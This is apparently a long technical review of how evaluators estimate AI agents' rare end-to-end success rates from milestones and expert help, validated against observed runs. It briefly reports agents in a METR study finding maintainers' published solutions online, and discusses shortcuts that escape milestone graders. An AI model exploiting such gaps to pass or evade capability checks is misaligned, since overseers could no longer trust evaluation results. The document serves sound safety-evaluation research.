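# Validating milestone- and hint-based predictions against observed end-to-end success rates

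## The estimates and how they are checked

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files or browse the web. Before a developer releases one, evaluators give it long tasks and count how often it finishes them. On the tasks that matter most for safety, such as breaking into a server or copying the model onto rented machines, the count is often zero. Fifty failed attempts could mean that the agent cannot do the task at all, but an agent that succeeds once in 400 tries would usually score zero too. That success rate is a concern because users of a released system may try the task far more than 400 times.

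Evaluators have therefore looked for ways to estimate success rates from failed runs. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a set of methods in 2024, and Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested two of them on ten tasks in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). Both methods predict the end-to-end success rate, which is the probability that an agent completes the whole task in one attempt, from the beginning and without help.

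Evaluators cannot check such a prediction on a task the agent never completes, but they can check it on easier tasks, where the agent succeeds often enough for them to measure its end-to-end success rate. They can also wait until a stronger model completes the hard task, then compare that result with what earlier models' partial progress suggested. This check is looser because the stronger model is a different agent. It can show whether partial progress was a useful guide to later success, but not whether the predicted success rate was accurate for the earlier model.

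### What partial progress buys

Suppose a task has two stages and the agent gets through each with probability 1/20, so it completes the task once in 400 attempts on average. An evaluator who does 100 full runs will see no successes 78% of the time, and will otherwise nearly always report a success rate of 1% or 2%, which is four or eight times too high. The estimate cannot be close to the true rate of 0.25%, because 100 runs only give rates in steps of one percentage point. About 95 of the runs will also end in stage one, so only about five will provide any evidence about stage two.

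The evaluator could instead stop each of the 100 runs when stage one ends and start another 100 at the beginning of stage two. This takes roughly the same effort, because each run covers only part of the task. Each stage yields about five successes, and the product of the two observed success rates estimates the end-to-end rate. In ten million simulated repetitions, this estimate had a variance 9.5 times lower than the one from counting full successes (the algebra gives 9.6). For a true rate of 0.25%, the standard error falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points, and the chance of an estimate of zero falls from 78% to about 1%.

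Højmark and colleagues prove more generally that if the task really is a series of necessary stages, the product of the stage estimates never has a larger variance than the end-to-end count with the same number of samples per stage. Adding stages reduces the error by less and less. In the example, the standard error with two stages is 65% of the true rate. With 100 runs per stage, it falls to 38% for four equally hard stages, 30% for eight and 27% for sixteen.

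Benchmarks also report partial progress for reasons other than prediction. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark paper on web agents, adds checkpoint scores because all-or-nothing success is too coarse a measure for such hard tasks. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) uses checkpoints to find where security agents fail. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to be bad at reusing a state it had reached earlier, but the checkpoints showed that it had mostly never reached that state. Such scores are useful for diagnosis, but they are not probabilities of success. An agent that always passes the first three of four checkpoints and always fails the last has an average checkpoint score of 75% but an end-to-end success rate of zero.

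### Estimates from milestones

A milestone is a defined intermediate result that marks partial progress through a task. The milestone estimate multiplies the success rates measured at each one:

P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2 given M1) × P(M3 given M1 and M2) × …

To measure the later factors, the evaluator has to start the agent partway through the task. Phuong and colleagues started it from prepared states, in which a human-written solution had already completed the earlier milestones. Højmark and colleagues started it from reached states, drawn at random from runs in which the agent had passed the previous milestone itself.

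The formula is the chain rule of probability, an identity that gives the chance of passing every milestone in order. It equals the end-to-end success rate only if every milestone is necessary, the order is fixed, and the starting states represent those the agent would reach on its own.

Breaking either of the first two can only make the estimate too low. If an agent finishes by the planned route in 2% of runs and by some other route in another 4%, the milestone estimate is 2% and the true rate is 6%. Some tasks are fairly safe from this error. In DeepMind's Bitcoin task, the agent downloads the software, creates a wallet and generates an address, and it is hard to see how anyone could do this in another order. Højmark and colleagues mention crosswords as a task with no natural order, and a large codebase with several bugs as one where an agent can reasonably start in several places. Even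 in DeepMind's own set, one task listed signing up for an online service before installing a web framework, though an agent could do these in either order.

The assumption about starting states is harder to judge because it can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose an agent passes the first milestone in 10% of runs. Half of those passes leave a tidy workspace, from which it passes the second milestone 40% of the time, and half leave a messy one, from which it passes 4% of the time. The true end-to-end success rate is 10% × 22%, or 2.2%. An evaluator who starts the second stage from a tidy human-written solution will estimate 10% × 40%, or 4%. If the agent works better with its own files than with someone else's, the same procedure can underestimate the rate.

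Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, state these conditions formally. In their model, the agent cannot skip milestones and has no alternative route. After any possible history, its chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than the rate measured from the prepared state. They call this link to deployment the transport assumption and point out that the evaluation itself never tests it. An upper bound on risk requires only that the measured rates be at least as high as the real ones, while a point estimate requires them to match.

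They also give an extreme example in which the assumption fails. In a series of attempts, either all succeed or all fail, depending on a hidden condition that is present with probability r. If two milestones are each measured from a fresh start, each has a success rate of r, so the product is r². But an agent that keeps its progress completes both with probability r, because if the first attempt succeeds, the second will too. When r is 1/20, the product is 1/400 and the true rate is 1/20. Milder hidden conditions are easy to imagine, such as an interpretation of the instructions that the model adopts at the start and keeps to the end.

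Engineers who simulate rare failures have multiplied stage rates in this way for decades, and their methods show how to get the starting states right. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes one such procedure for computer networks. Whenever a simulated run crosses a threshold on the way to failure, the program stores everything it needs to restart from that point, and the next stage begins from the stored points. The product of the stage rates is then unbiased under ideal independent sampling. For a language-model agent, the stored point would have to include the conversation so far, the files, the running programs and whatever the agent has changed on outside services. Starting the next stage from states the agent has reached comes closer to this than starting from a human-written solution. It works poorly when few runs pass the first milestone,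 because all the second-stage runs then start from the same handful of points.

### Estimates from help

Some tasks have no obvious milestones, and on others the agent fails at the first one. In these cases, Phuong and colleagues helped the agent and recorded how much help it needed. In their expert best-of-N method, the model writes N possible next steps, an expert picks the first useful one, and a formula turns the positions of the picks into a probability of success. Other evaluators give task-specific hints, such as a plan, an intermediate answer or a guiding question, and count how many the model needs to complete the task.

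Both methods are based on the idea that a model that needs little help is close to succeeding without any. This is plausible for ranking models, but to estimate a probability, the evaluator must convert the amount of help into a chance of success, and no rule as general as the chain rule does this. Højmark and colleagues compare expert selection with importance sampling, a statistical technique that deliberately oversamples rare cases and then scales the result back down. Scaling correctly requires knowing how much more likely the help made each step, which an expert's choice alone does not show. Estimates based on help therefore depend on checks against observed rates even more than milestone estimates do.

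### Comparing a prediction with a rate

The simplest comparison is a plot, with the predicted rate on one axis, the observed rate on the other and a diagonal where the two agree. Calibration is this agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A reader can measure the distance from the diagonal as a difference or as a ratio, and at low rates the choice changes the verdict. In each of these invented cases the prediction is one percentage point too low:

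| Predicted | Observed | Predicted ÷ observed | Attempts per success, predicted | Attempts per success, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71% | 0.99 | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.50 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.09 | 1,000 | 91 |

The prediction in the first row is excellent, but the one in the last row is bad. An agent with a 0.1% success rate has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, while an agent with a 1.1% rate has a 67% chance. On a plot with linear axes, the last point would still be almost on the diagonal.

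Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, deal with a purer form of the same scoring problem. They estimate how often small language models output a particular token when the true frequency lies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Squared error is useless across such a range, because the largest rates dominate the total and a method that always answers zero looks nearly perfect on the rest. They want a penalty that depends on the relative error, and they want to set separately how much an underestimate costs. Earlier work on the problem used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true rate q and an estimate p is

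q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

On this scale, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Penalizing underestimates more is probably right for a dangerous capability, since an underestimate can lead people to miss a real risk, while an overestimate wastes effort. The penalty becomes infinite when the estimate is zero, which is common with rare events, so Parulekar and Liu add a small constant that keeps it large but finite. Their experiments also show that the choice of penalty can change which estimator scores best. Their own estimator had the lower bias and scored better in two of three models when errors in both directions were penalized about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could score better once the penalty for underestimates was much larger.

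Coverage is a third measure, for methods that report a range. It is the share of cases in which the true rate lies inside the reported interval or below the reported upper bound. Phuong and colleagues ran the agent ten times at each milestone and reported the upper end of a 97.5% Bayesian credible interval, so their method produces an upper bound even when every run fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that a credible bound does not guarantee how often the procedure errs at any fixed true rate, so that error rate has to be measured by testing the procedure.

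Coverage takes many tasks to measure. If a method's intervals contain the true value 97.5% of the time, there is still a 22% chance of at least one miss in ten tasks, but only about a 2% chance of two or more. So the single miss that Højmark and colleagues found in ten tasks under one grading rule is consistent with chance, while the seven they found under another are far more than chance would explain. A method can also achieve high coverage just by giving wide intervals, since an upper bound of 100% is never too low.

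### The observed rate is an estimate too

All of these measures treat the observed success rate as the true rate, but it is only an estimate from a sample of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes a task's true success probability p from the pass rate observed in N independent runs, which varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative error, √((1 − p)/(pN)), which grows quickly as p falls.

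An evaluator needs 25 end-to-end runs to measure a success rate of 50% with a relative standard error of 20%. For the same precision, a rate of 10% takes 225 runs, and a rate of 1% takes about 2,475. The one-in-400 task from the earlier example takes 9,975 runs, or more than a year of machine time at an hour per run. The milestone estimate saves the most runs when the success rate is lowest, which is also when checking it takes the most runs.

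Evaluators more often find 100 runs feasible, but an observed success rate of 1% is then a single success, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 0.025% to 5.4%, a factor of more than 200. If a method predicted 0.1% for that task, the observed rate would be ten times the prediction. But an agent whose true rate is 0.1% succeeds at least once in 100 runs about 10% of the time, so one such task is weak evidence against the method, while several underestimates across tasks would be much stronger evidence.

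Estimates are hardest to check on tasks that an agent has never solved in testing. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, tested a coding agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, on problems from public Python projects, and counted a task as solved if hidden tests passed. One unchanged version of the agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each, over two sessions. The session totals were similar, at 103 and 97 successful runs out of 512 each. The agent solved 10 tasks on all eight attempts and never solved 83. Two modified versions then made a combined eight more attempts at each of those 83 tasks. Ten of these 664 runs succeeded, across seven tasks.

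Nguyen does not credit the modifications with bringing seven new tasks within reach, because an agent that solves a task in one run of ten will fail eight runs in a row 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). A few late successes on such tasks would be expected even if the agent had not changed. The other 76 tasks stayed unsolved in all sixteen runs, and the results don't show which of them have a true success rate of zero and which have a rate of 1% or 2%. A validation that recorded all 83 tasks as 0% would count any small positive prediction as an error, though in some cases the prediction would have been right.

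More runs per task reduce this kind of noise but not the noise from differences between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of an average over M tasks into these two parts, and the second shrinks only as M grows. The same applies when checking a prediction method. A thousand runs on each of ten tasks would show precisely how well the method does on those ten, but it could still do better or worse on an eleventh, especially if someone picked the ten because they divide neatly into stages.

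The predicted and observed success rates must also be for the same number of attempts. Many benchmarks report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a task with a 1% success rate per attempt has a pass@100 of 63%. An accurate one-attempt prediction would look far too low if compared with that pass@100 figure.

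### What counts as a success

The observed success rate depends on the grader, even with unlimited runs. Milletarì and Kundu define success probability for a combination of agent and grading rule. Switching graders can change the rate by more than any of the sampling errors above.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measured one such gap in August 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the hidden automated tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions in 38% of runs (plus or minus 19 points). METR's staff then picked one run per task at random, read 15 of the submissions, and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the automated tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had deficient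 documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix.

With only 15 submissions, a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%. The two projects also hold contributors to high standards, so the gap may be narrower elsewhere. A prediction of 35% for these tasks would have looked very accurate when compared with the automated tests, but far too high when compared with the human review. METR also had to discard several runs in which the agent had found the maintainers' published solution online. An automatic grader would have passed those runs, and a list of milestones would not have included a stage for finding the solution online.

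In the METR case the stricter grader was more realistic, but for milestone estimates the more lenient one tends to be. Højmark and colleagues graded full runs by two rules. Under idealized grading, a run succeeds only if the agent passes every milestone in the set order and gives the right final answer, which makes the first two assumptions of the product formula true by construction. Under outcome-based grading, the right final answer is enough. This rule always gives an equal or higher success rate, and it is closer to what people want to know about a dangerous task, because an agent that steals a password has succeeded whatever route it took. A close match between the estimated and observed rates under idealized grading shows that the multiplication and the starting states are sound, but not how many successes the milestones miss.

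## Milestone products tested on ten agent tasks

Højmark and colleagues ran what still appears to be the most direct test of milestone estimates. The estimates matched the observed rates on nine of the ten tasks under idealized grading, but were too low on all ten under outcome-based grading.

The team first published these results on the AI Alignment Forum in July 2024, in *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, fidgetsinner and colleagues, 2024). The post gives the same figures as the later paper and more detail on why some estimates failed. The paper followed in September, and the SoLaR 2024 workshop accepted it as a poster.

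### How the test worked

In these small tasks, the agent can use a terminal, run Python code and submit answers, with at most 30 messages of up to 1,024 tokens each. In "scavenger hunt", it goes through folders and opens text files, each with a puzzle that leads to the next file. In "marathon pace", it calculates how long the runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to cover the distance from the Earth to the Moon. "Double then double" is a simple baseline in which the agent submits 1, then keeps doubling the number and submitting the result, through eight milestones. Højmark and colleagues adapted four of the tasks from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. They picked tasks in which each stage depends on the result of the one before, so the test favours the method.

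GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four. Both were current OpenAI models in 2024 and are far weaker than today's.

The team prompted the agent to submit an intermediate answer at each milestone, and software compared the answer with the correct one. To measure the end-to-end rate, they ran each task 100 times from the beginning. For the milestone estimate, they ran the agent 100 times up to its first submission and saved the text of each run, along with the number of messages it had left. For each later milestone, they did another 100 partial runs. Each started from a saved run picked at random from those that had passed the previous milestone, and continued to the next submission. The ten tasks have 32 milestones in total, so the milestone estimate took 3,200 partial runs, compared with 1,000 full runs for the end-to-end rate.

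Because the later stages start from states the agent had reached, the ten comparisons test a variant of DeepMind's method. Only one extra experiment, on the hardest task, tests human-written starting states. The full runs also used the same prompt as the partial ones, so the observed rates are for an agent that was told how the evaluator had divided up the task. An agent without that information might do better or worse.

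The team turned the stage counts into an estimate using DeepMind's Bayesian formula with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely before the first run. This adds one pass and one failure to each stage's count. The formula gives a mean, used as the milestone estimate, and a 97.5% quantile, used as an upper bound.

| Task | Model | Milestones | Observed rate, idealized grading | Milestone estimate | 97.5% upper quantile | Observed rate, outcome-based grading |
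|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Marathon pace | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 20% | 17.6% | 23.2% | 25% |
| Fibonacci square | GPT-4o | 3 | 27% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 29% |
| Debugging program | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 30% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 40% |
| Secret Santa | GPT-4o | 3 | 38% | 31.7% | 39.8% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | GPT-4o | 5 | 46% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 79% |
| Freon volume | GPT-4o | 2 | 58% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 91% |
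| Collatz sequence | GPT-4o | 3 | 72% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 76% |
| Food sales | GPT-4o | 2 | 73% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 95% |
| Double then double | GPT-3.5 | 8 | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% |

### The match under idealized grading

Under idealized grading, the estimate differs from the observed rate by 3.8 percentage points on average and by 6.8 at most. For most of the tasks, the combined sampling error of the two figures is around six points, so even a perfect method would have produced differences of this size.

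The match is less impressive than it looks, because a product of stage rates can equal the full success rate by arithmetic alone. *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent has to leave one building, travel outdoors and enter another, shows why. If N runs start, N₁ pass the first stage and N₂ of those pass the second, the stage rates are N₁/N and N₂/N₁. Their product is N₂/N, the share of runs that pass both stages. This holds for any set of runs, even if the stages are not independent. If Højmark and colleagues had taken their stage rates from the same 100 full runs, the match would have been perfect on every task but would not have been evidence that milestone products can predict success.

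Because the stage rates came from separate runs, the experiment tests whether an agent that restarts from a saved run passes the next stage as often as one that never stopped. On nine of the ten tasks, there is no sign of a difference. This is useful to know because a restart could easily go wrong. The evaluator might fail to restore part of the agent's situation, or the few runs that passed the early stages might be unusual.

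The estimates do lean slightly low. Eight of the ten are below the observed rate, and the average error is −1.7 points. The uniform prior could explain most of this, because an extra pass and an extra failure pull a high stage rate down. If an agent passes each of five stages 84% of the time, the prior lowers the product from 41.8% to 40.2%. ("Double then double" does not fit this recipe exactly. With 100 samples at each of eight milestones, even a perfect record would give an estimate of 92.4%, so the team must have done something different for that row.)

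Under idealized grading, the observed rate exceeds the upper bound on only one task, "agent script" (1% versus 0.3%). The bound accounts for noise in the stage counts but not in the observed rate. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that even if every estimate were unbiased, about one observed rate in ten would exceed its bound.

### The misses under outcome-based grading

When only the final answer counts, the observed rate is above the upper bound on seven tasks. Højmark and colleagues count all seven as failures of the interval, treating the observed rates as exact. The last column below is this report's own calculation from their published figures. It gives the chance that 100 runs would produce a rate at least as high as the observed one if the true success rate were exactly at the method's upper bound.

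| Task | Upper bound | Observed, outcome-based | Chance of a rate this high if the true rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collatz sequence | 75.3% | 76% | 49% |
| Marathon pace | 23.2% | 25% | 37% |
| Secret Santa | 39.8% | 48% | 6% |
| Agent script | 0.3% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 84.4% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Scavenger hunt | 47.7% | 79% | less than one in a million |
| Freon volume | 64.9% | 91% | less than one in a million |

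The results for "Collatz sequence" and "marathon pace" are well within sampling error, so they don't count against the method. "Secret Santa" is borderline. The other four are real misses, and two are very large. The upper bound clearly failed on four tasks out of ten, when it should fail on one in forty.

The milestone estimate is too low by an average of 13.8 points against outcome-based rates, compared with 1.7 under idealized grading. Both comparisons use the same estimates and the same 100 full runs per task, which the team graded twice, so the whole difference comes from runs that reached the right final answer without passing every milestone in order. These made up 121 of the 582 runs that ended in a correct answer, or about one in five.

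They were spread very unevenly across the tasks. "Scavenger hunt" and "freon volume" had 33 each and "food sales" had 22, while "double then double" had none. The number of milestones does not explain this, since "freon volume" has two and "double then double" has eight. The spread more likely depends on how much the agent needs each intermediate answer. An agent can't submit the eighth number in a doubling sequence without working out the seventh, but given a table of sales figures, it can write one script that goes straight to the final total.

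The average gap between the two grading rules is 12.1 points. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, found a nearly equal gap of 10.5 to 11.0 points between a lenient and a strict grader for four systems. The strict grader was the right one there, because the lenient grader read only the agent's reply, while the strict one also checked the agent's actions and the software's final state. An agent that tells a customer it has changed a booking has failed if the booking is still the same. In Højmark and colleagues' tasks, however, the strict rule counts real successes as failures.

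### The hardest task

"Agent script" is the only one of the ten tasks with a success rate even close to the rates that milestone estimates are meant to measure. The agent has to modify a simple program, run it, and then modify it again based on the output. The milestone estimate was 0.1%. One of 100 full runs succeeded under idealized grading, and three succeeded under outcome-based grading.

According to the forum post, only seven of the 100 first-stage runs passed, and Højmark and colleagues thought all seven solutions were poor. The second stage started 100 times from these seven runs, or about 14 times from each. The published figures match what the formula gives if none of those 100 attempts passed. With the extra pass and failure from the prior, the stage rates are 8/102 and 1/102, and their product is 0.08%, which rounds to 0.1%. The prior therefore strongly affected the estimate.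 Similar arithmetic produced smaller figures elsewhere. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point to a four-milestone task in DeepMind's study where two models each failed all forty of their stage runs and the reported upper bound was below one in 2,700.

The team then repeated the second stage, starting the agent from a human-written solution to the first, and the overall estimate rose to 4.3%. This implies that the agent passed the second stage in roughly 55% of attempts, compared with close to 0% when it started from its own work. GPT-3.5 could evidently make the second change to a well-written program but not to its own programs.

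The estimate was ten times too low when the second stage started from the agent's own runs, but more than four times too high when it started from the human solution. DeepMind's original procedure would have used the human solution, so in this case it would have erred on the side of caution. This doesn't always hold, because Højmark and colleagues found in early experiments that human-written solutions could bias the results in either direction.

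The low estimate from the agent's own runs is harder to explain, because in principle those runs are the right place to start. Højmark and colleagues attribute it to compounding errors, where poor first-stage solutions make the second stage more likely to fail. But the agent also has to work from those poor solutions in a full run, so their quality alone would lower the observed rate as much as the estimate. The small number of saved solutions is a better explanation. Suppose that one first-stage pass in seven leaves a program that the agent can always finish, and the other six leave it stuck. With a first-stage pass rate of 7%, the agent would then complete the task 1% of the time, which matches the observed rate. But there is a 34% chance that seven saved passes include no program the agent can finish, in which case every second-stage run fails, however many the evaluator does.

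In that situation, the interval is also much too narrow, because the formula treats 100 runs from seven starting points as 100 independent runs. The paper's variance proof makes a similar assumption, since it treats the stage estimates as independent when it multiplies them. Parulekar and Liu describe adaptive multilevel splitting, a rare-event method from outside AI that addresses this problem. It also copies the samples that survive each stage, but then changes the copies at random while keeping them past the threshold, so the next stage starts from many different points. It is not clear how to do this with an agent's run, where a small change early on can alter everything after it. The simple alternative is to allocate more of the budget to the first stage. A thousand first-stage runs would have produced about 70 starting points, which in the example above would almost certainly have included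 some good ones.

All of this assumes that the true rate is about 1%, which one success in 100 runs does not establish. Højmark and colleagues note that even a 99.99% interval around the milestone estimate would have excluded the observed rate, and they call the task a significant outlier. But at a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 runs is about 10%, and at a true rate of 4.3%, the chance of no more than one is about 7%. The single success counts about equally against both estimates, so it cannot show which was closer. A thousand full runs would have shown this, since about one success would be expected at 0.1% and 43 at 4.3%.

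The outcome-based result is slightly more informative. Three successes in 100 give an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 8.5%, which excludes both the 0.1% estimate and its upper bound of 0.3%. The milestone estimate from the agent's own runs was therefore at least several times too low as a prediction of correct final answers. How well it predicted planned-route successes is still uncertain.

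### Routes that the milestones missed

Højmark and colleagues suggest several reasons why an agent can finish a task without passing the milestones that the evaluator set.

One possible explanation is a different order of stages, but the researchers chose their own tasks to avoid this, so it probably accounts for few of the 121 runs.

A later stage may also depend only weakly on an earlier one. In one task, a subtask had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed every earlier subtask could still guess correctly one time in 12. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) notes that in multi-stage reasoning generally, a second stage can succeed with or without a correct result from the first, though at different rates. Even if every run failed the earlier stages, guessing the answer would add only about eight points to the success rate, while the two largest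 gaps are 33 points.

The agent may also approach a task in a way that the evaluator did not think of. In one maths problem, most likely "marathon pace", a milestone expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Its method was valid, but its intermediate number did not match the milestone.

Finally, the agent may pass a milestone without the grader detecting it. Højmark and colleagues saw models submit with the wrong syntax or fail to submit. A model can also do part of the reasoning without writing it down. In some runs, models correctly guessed the output of a long program they had never executed.

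These causes call for different remedies. If the agent did the intermediate work and the grader missed it, a better grader would close the gap and the milestone method would be sound. If the agent skipped the stage, no grader can help, and the evaluator has to add the second route to the calculation or accept an estimate that covers only the first. The published results do not break down the 121 runs by cause. In "scavenger hunt", for example, the agent could have forgotten to submit the answer to a puzzle, which would be a grading fault, or it could have listed every folder and opened the last file directly, which would be a real shortcut.

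For a safety evaluation, the shortcut is the more worrying possibility. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume there are no shortcuts when they derive their upper bounds, and they cite Højmark and colleagues' underestimates as a reason for caution about the transport assumption. On all of the ten tasks except "agent script", the missed routes made the estimate wrong by at most a factor of two. But at very low success rates, a missed route could account for almost all of the risk.

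### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test with newer models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares six ways of forecasting benchmark scores from inputs such as training compute and release date, and does not revisit milestones. It was the next paper by four of the test's five authors.

The closest newer result comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long chains of calls to online services. Each chain has up to 20 segments, and the benchmark also tests every segment separately. GPT-5.5 passed the separate segments 94.9% of the time on average. Raising that rate to the 20th power predicts a success rate of about 35% for a full chain, but the observed rate was 72.7%.

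The predictions are too low, as in 2024, and partly for the same reason. A full chain passes if its final answer and state are right, along with the earlier checks that later segments depend on, so the agent can pass without getting every intermediate result right. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest of the gap to real competence at long tasks. However, it is a weaker test of the milestone method because it measures each segment alone, rather than from a state the agent has reached by completing the previous ones. It shows that products of stage rates can still be far too low with a model from 2026, but it cannot show whether the close match that Højmark and colleagues found under idealized grading would hold up.

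### Where the method still fits

Højmark and colleagues conclude that evaluators should not rely on milestone estimates for critical decisions about realistic tasks, and that only the plain end-to-end count is trustworthy among the methods they examined. They also ran the expert best-of-N method on the same ten tasks, and it was further from the observed rate than the milestone estimate on nine of them. They still see a use for milestones on a narrow class of tasks, such as DeepMind's Bitcoin task, that have only one sensible route with stages that can happen in only one order. On these tasks, they expect milestone estimates to be more precise than full runs for the same effort.

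The idealized-grading results support this. If the planned route is the only one, idealized and outcome-based grading are equivalent, and the estimate matched the idealized rate on nine tasks. But it is hard to know in advance whether a task has only one route. Højmark and colleagues built "scavenger hunt" so that each file leads to the next, and most readers of its description would call it strictly sequential, yet 42% of its successful runs did not follow the plan. Even the Bitcoin task may have a shortcut. An address is an encoded form of a public key, and a capable programmer can generate a key and its address with a short script, without wallet software. The models that DeepMind tested were unlikely to do this, but a stronger one might.

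Few of the tasks that safety evaluators care about divide into stages as easily as the Bitcoin task. Højmark and colleagues reviewed METR's public task suite and judged that most of its tasks do not divide easily. One asks the agent to build a website for playing hexagonal chess, and the agent could use any of several web frameworks and many designs for the game logic. Human-written starting points would make this worse, because they commit the agent to one design for all the later stages. DeepMind's team also found milestones hard to define for a task about a self-spreading computer program, because so much depended on the behaviour of the language model that the program called.

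Automatic grading of milestones restricts the class of tasks further, because the evaluator has to tell the agent what to submit and when, which reveals the plan. That rules out any task whose main difficulty is finding the right approach. Højmark and colleagues mention designing experiments for a new biological weapon, where choosing the experiment may be much harder than carrying it out. A language model could grade the milestones without explicit submissions, but on a task that models rarely solve, it would be grading work it could not reliably do itself.

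## Expert choices converted into a success probability

Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N as a fallback where milestones gave no estimate. When Højmark and colleagues tested it on their ten tasks, it underestimated the success rate on every one, by an average of 55 percentage points.

### From choices to a probability

At each step, the model writes N possible messages. The evaluator sorts them from most to least likely, using the probability the model gives to each whole message. An expert reads down the list and takes the first message they think will make progress. The agent acts on that message, and the process repeats until the run ends. This order favours short messages, because each extra word multiplies the message's probability by a number below one. A long script that would help can therefore rank below a short remark that wouldn't.

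If the expert chooses the message at position i, the formula counts log2(i(i+1)) bits of help. A total of b bits converts to a success probability of 2 to the power −b, so each choice multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i+1)). The first position is 1 bit, or a factor of 1/2. The second is 2.6 bits (1/6), the third is 3.6 bits (1/12), and the sixteenth is 8.1 bits (1/272). If the expert chooses positions 1, 3 and 1 in turn, the estimate for the task is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

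The formula comes from information theory, where identifying an item with prior probability π takes −log2(π) bits. Phuong and colleagues gave position i a prior of 1/(i(i+1)). These priors sum to one over an infinite list and fall slowly. Position 10 gets 1/110, whereas a prior that halves at each position would give it 1/1,024. Højmark and colleagues consider the 1/(i(i+1)) prior reasonable, but it is the same for every model, task and step, so it doesn't reflect how often the model would have written the chosen message.

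For tasks where expert help also failed, Phuong and colleagues computed, as a last resort, the probability that the model would write out a human's solution word for word. This counts only one of the many ways to solve a task, so it could underestimate the model's chance of success by many orders of magnitude.

### Eight easy steps

GPT-3.5 completed the eight trivial steps of "double then double" in 96% of runs. An expert guiding it only has to accept the first message at each step, which gives an estimate of (1/2)^8, or 0.39%, consistent with the published estimate of 0.4%.

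The formula can't give an estimate above 50% for a one-step task, even if the agent always succeeds. Each additional step halves that maximum, so at the test's limit of 30 messages it is about one in a billion.

The test used three guided runs per task. Its results are compared with the outcome-based success rates from 100 unguided runs, because a guided run also counted as a success if its final answer was right.

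| Task | Observed rate, outcome-based grading | Expert best-of-N estimate | Observed ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 0.8% | 4 |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 0.0% | more than 500 |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 1.7% | 17 |
| Debugging program | 40% | 5.0% | 8 |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 1.7% | 28 |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% | 6 |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 0.4% | about 200 |
| Freon volume | 91% | 0.2% | about 450 |
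| Food sales | 95% | 5.5% | 17 |
| Double then double | 96% | 0.4% | about 240 |

The rank correlation between the estimated and observed rates is only about 0.06, so an evaluator could not reliably use the estimates to rank tasks, or correct them by scaling them all up by a similar factor. For example, "Agent script", the task the model was worst at, has a higher estimate than "double then double", the task it was best at.

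Højmark and colleagues left failed guided runs out of the mean, because a probability of zero would give an infinite number of bits. Excluding these runs can only raise the estimates, which were still far too low. It may also leave some means based on only one or two runs. The paper gives 16 messages per step and the team's earlier forum post gives ten, though the estimates are identical. This difference hardly affects the results, since the factor for any given position is the same in both lists.

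### The missing weight

Højmark and colleagues explain the underestimates in terms of importance sampling, as the result of using the wrong weight. The correct weight for a success x is p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model produces x on its own and q(x) is the probability that it produces x with the expert's help.

The right weight for a step is the share of the model's messages that are useful. Suppose that share is 90% and the expert keeps drawing until a useful message appears. Each useful message is then 1/0.9 times as likely as it was without the expert, so its weight should be 0.9. At a trivial step the right weight is close to 1, but the formula never gives more than 1/2.

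The formula does better at hard steps than the test suggests. The table below shows the average factor for one step if the model writes 16 messages, the list is in random order, and the expert can always tell which are useful. Like the test, the last column leaves out runs in which none of the 16 messages is useful.

| True share of useful messages | Average factor, failures counted as zero | Average factor, failures left out |
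|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.93% | 6.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.094% | 5.9% |

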